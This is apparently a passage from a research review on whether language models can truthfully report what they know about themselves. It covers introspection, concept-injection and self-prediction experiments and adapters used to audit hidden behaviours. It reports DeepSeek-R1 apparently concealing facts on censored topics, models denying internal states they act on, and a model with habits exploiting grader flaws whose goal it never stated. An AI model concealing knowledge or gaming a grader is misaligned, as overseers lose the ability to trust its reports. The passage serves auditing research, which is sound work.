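By these tests, GPT-5's missing Wikipedia facts look mostly like failed retrieval, because it recalled many of them when it used reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's gaps on censored subjects look like concealment, because it left out facts even with reasoning but supplied them when the surrounding text changed.

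A model can use a fact but fail to report it without any training to conceal, even though this looks like the most incriminating sign. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character had random preferences, which the training data never stated. The researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices and compared them with the ones it reported. Early in training, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

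At the early stage, the model acted on information that it couldn't yet describe. So a checker who finds a model using a fact it denies knowing should also find out whether the denials cluster around particular topics and whether they persist when the question changes.

### Can a model predict itself?

A model's statement "That is all I know" would be better evidence that its account is complete if models had privileged access to their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. A correct report isn't enough to show privileged access. The paper cites an experiment in which a model seemed to report its own temperature setting but relied on surface cues that anyone could have used.

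In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by having two models predict the same behaviour. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of a reply. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the same features of Llama's answers, using the same number and mix of examples. On tasks that weren't in the training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

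They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further fine-tuning, without telling it what its new answers would be. Its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

But the ability was narrow. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a challenge such as "Are you sure?" (74.5 against 76.5 per cent). Models also failed to predict the length of their own responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a feature of its answer by first working out the answer internally, which it can do only when the answer is short. If they are right, the ability won't help with accounts, because a model can't work out a whole list before it writes the first item.

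These models had special training in self-prediction. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also looked for the ability in models without that training. The researchers showed a model a question it had already answered, told it, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. The model couldn't see its earlier answer, so it had to predict what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often when told the first answer was wrong than when told it had been lost. But the researchers suspect that all but one of the models may have used a strategy other than self-prediction.

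### Reports of what a model knows

Tests of factual knowledge bear more directly on accounts, and their results are more discouraging. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models which of two names they recognised better and turned the answers into a ranking for each model. The rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely a whole panel of models recognised each name, but about zero with the model's own record on names it demonstrably knew. Rankings from three companies' models also agreed closely with one another, at about 0.90.

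The models' answers seem to have reflected how famous a name is, which the models could learn from their shared training text. The answers were reliable in one respect, since they almost never ranked an invented name above one the model knew. If the woman in Lyon asks how much a model knows about her, the reply may therefore be little more than an estimate of how well known someone like her would be.

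*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examines knowledge that a model holds but can't bring out, as when a person has a word on the tip of their tongue. Models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they felt they would know an answer, and the ratings were no better than chance. Across 14 models, the number of tip-of-the-tongue states each model reported ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B, while a count based on behaviour ranged only from 132 to 521. Reporting style was consistent across sizes within each model family, so it probably reflects how the developer trained the models.

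The same researchers found that the average failure rate of five other models was a better predictor of which items a model would fail on than any probe on the model's own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), for two of the three models, probes on a model's own states predicted its correctness on factual questions about as well as probes on other models' states. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise reports no consistent advantage for models that judge their own answers. These comparisons may miss some private knowledge because models tend to find the same questions hard, so the informative questions are those that one model gets right and another gets wrong.

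Models might conceal some of what they know about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a small test of this using a list experiment, a survey method for sensitive questions in which respondents state only how many items on a list apply to them, so nobody can tell which ones. Models showed no more self-knowledge with this added privacy, which counts against concealment as the explanation for poor self-reports, at least in the smaller models tested.

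### Concepts added to a model's internal states

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept and claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept.

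Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But in one trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote even though it denied noticing anything, again without any training to conceal.

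Detecting an injected concept was easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect 53.9 per cent of injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The models appear to have detected that something was odd and then guessed what it was. A model might similarly recognise a name and then make up the details.

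Even a model's report of noticing an injected thought is unreliable evidence of self-knowledge. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the strongest confirmation so far, because it traces the ability to particular components. In Gemma3-27B, one group of features promotes the answer "No" by default. When there is an injection, other features in earlier layers activate and suppress that default. The original pretrained model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers didn't produce it.

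Training had also taught Gemma to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in its internal states that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "No". In the middle layers, the injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000, but later layers suppressed this effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also looks for weak signals of this kind in the output probabilities of a smaller Qwen model. A denial may therefore be a trained habit that overrides evidence within the model, closer to learned caution than to deliberate deception.

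Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect injections. They added trials that left the model's activations untouched but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference. Their success in the original test may mean only that they can tell when something is unusual.

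Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which the prompt contradicted a fact stored in the model, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model then had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its internal states favoured its own answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier given only representations of the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time. The model could therefore have reached its score without examining its own states, perhaps by relying on how common the names are.

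How much such a test proves also depends on how difficult it is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a probe found the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 per cent. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6 per cent. But a probe could find the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model could learn to report it without any wider ability to inspect its internal states. A failure isn't conclusive either. When the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent.

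None of these experiments tests whether a model can tell which facts are stored in its weights. An injection is active while the model answers, and is often strong enough to disturb its processing. When a model finishes its list about the harbour engineer, her birthplace may not be active anywhere in the model, so even a perfect detector of unusual states would not find it.

### Training a model to report what it learned

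Some researchers train models to give better reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy it was added to describe its own behaviour. Finally, they added the adapter to models with behaviours that were not in its training data.

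On AuditBench's 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time using the adapter, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. Another model had 52 known habits that exploited flaws in an automated grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, including one it had learned without direct training, compared with 2 without the adapter. Even with the adapter, the model never stated the goal that linked these habits, which was to get high scores from the grader.

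The adapter also has serious weaknesses as a tool for completing a list. It often reports behaviours from its own training that the model in question doesn't have. An equivalent adapter for facts could fill a person's account with details about other people. It is also better at describing recent changes than long-standing traits. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the weights of each fine-tuned copy as

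θ_i = θ_0 + τ_i

where θ_0 is the original model's weights and τ_i is the change from fine-tuning. The adapter learns to describe τ_i. But what a model knows about the woman in Lyon, it probably learned in pretraining, so that knowledge is in θ_0. When Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already in the original model, the adapter reported them in only 8 and 10 per cent of replies, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when fine-tuning had added them afterwards.

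Even an accurate report may have no causal link to what it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report individual internal values, such as how active one neuron was when the model read a certain word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed a neuron's value, many of the reports didn't change to match, particularly for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other clues.

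Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by including replaced values in the training, which minimised

w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values + penalty for changing the model's ordinary output

The weight w sets the balance between the two kinds of error. With this training, the reports tracked the replaced values much better and were more accurate on unfamiliar text. The improvement didn't extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so each new part of the model needed more data.

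A related test may show whether a report is grounded without the checker knowing the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues measured which added weights mattered most when a model made a choice and which mattered most when it reported its preferences. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported faithfully and 0.08 in 32 matched models that didn't. A checker might likewise compare what a model uses to answer "Where was she born?" with what it uses to claim that its list is complete.

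### A useful instrument or learned talk?

One view of these results is that self-reports can become useful with better training. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to a model's internal states more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and they argue from this that adapters mostly bring out information that is already easy for the model to put into words. On this view, accounts are poor mainly because models lack suitable training, which developers can provide by planting known facts and rewarding complete lists.

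The opposing view is that models have learned how people and chatbots talk about what they know, and that their reports have no dependable link to the weights. This fits the rankings that followed fame, the family-specific reporting styles, the guesses of "apple" and the accurate reports that did not reflect replaced values. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair for current states and simple behaviour. For stored facts, the untrained reports tested so far support the sceptical view.

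The two views are partly compatible, because a report could be uninformative by default and become informative after training. But they differ on what that training would achieve for facts, and an experiment could test this. Researchers could make two copies of a model that differ only in how much they learned about the harbour engineer, with four facts in one and eight in the other. Both sets of documents would mention her name equally often, so that familiarity with it wouldn't indicate how many facts a copy had learned. Both copies would then get the same adapter, trained on other invented people, and be asked how many facts they know about her and what those facts are.

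The claim that self-reports have no dependable link to the weights would be wrong for trained models if, across many such pairs, the reported numbers followed the true ones better than the predictions of a second model trained on the same reports did. The case for an instrument would be much weaker if the two copies gave the same number, if the adapter produced as many facts for a copy that had never read about her, or if a copy still reported "Porto" after "Braga" replaced it in training. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.
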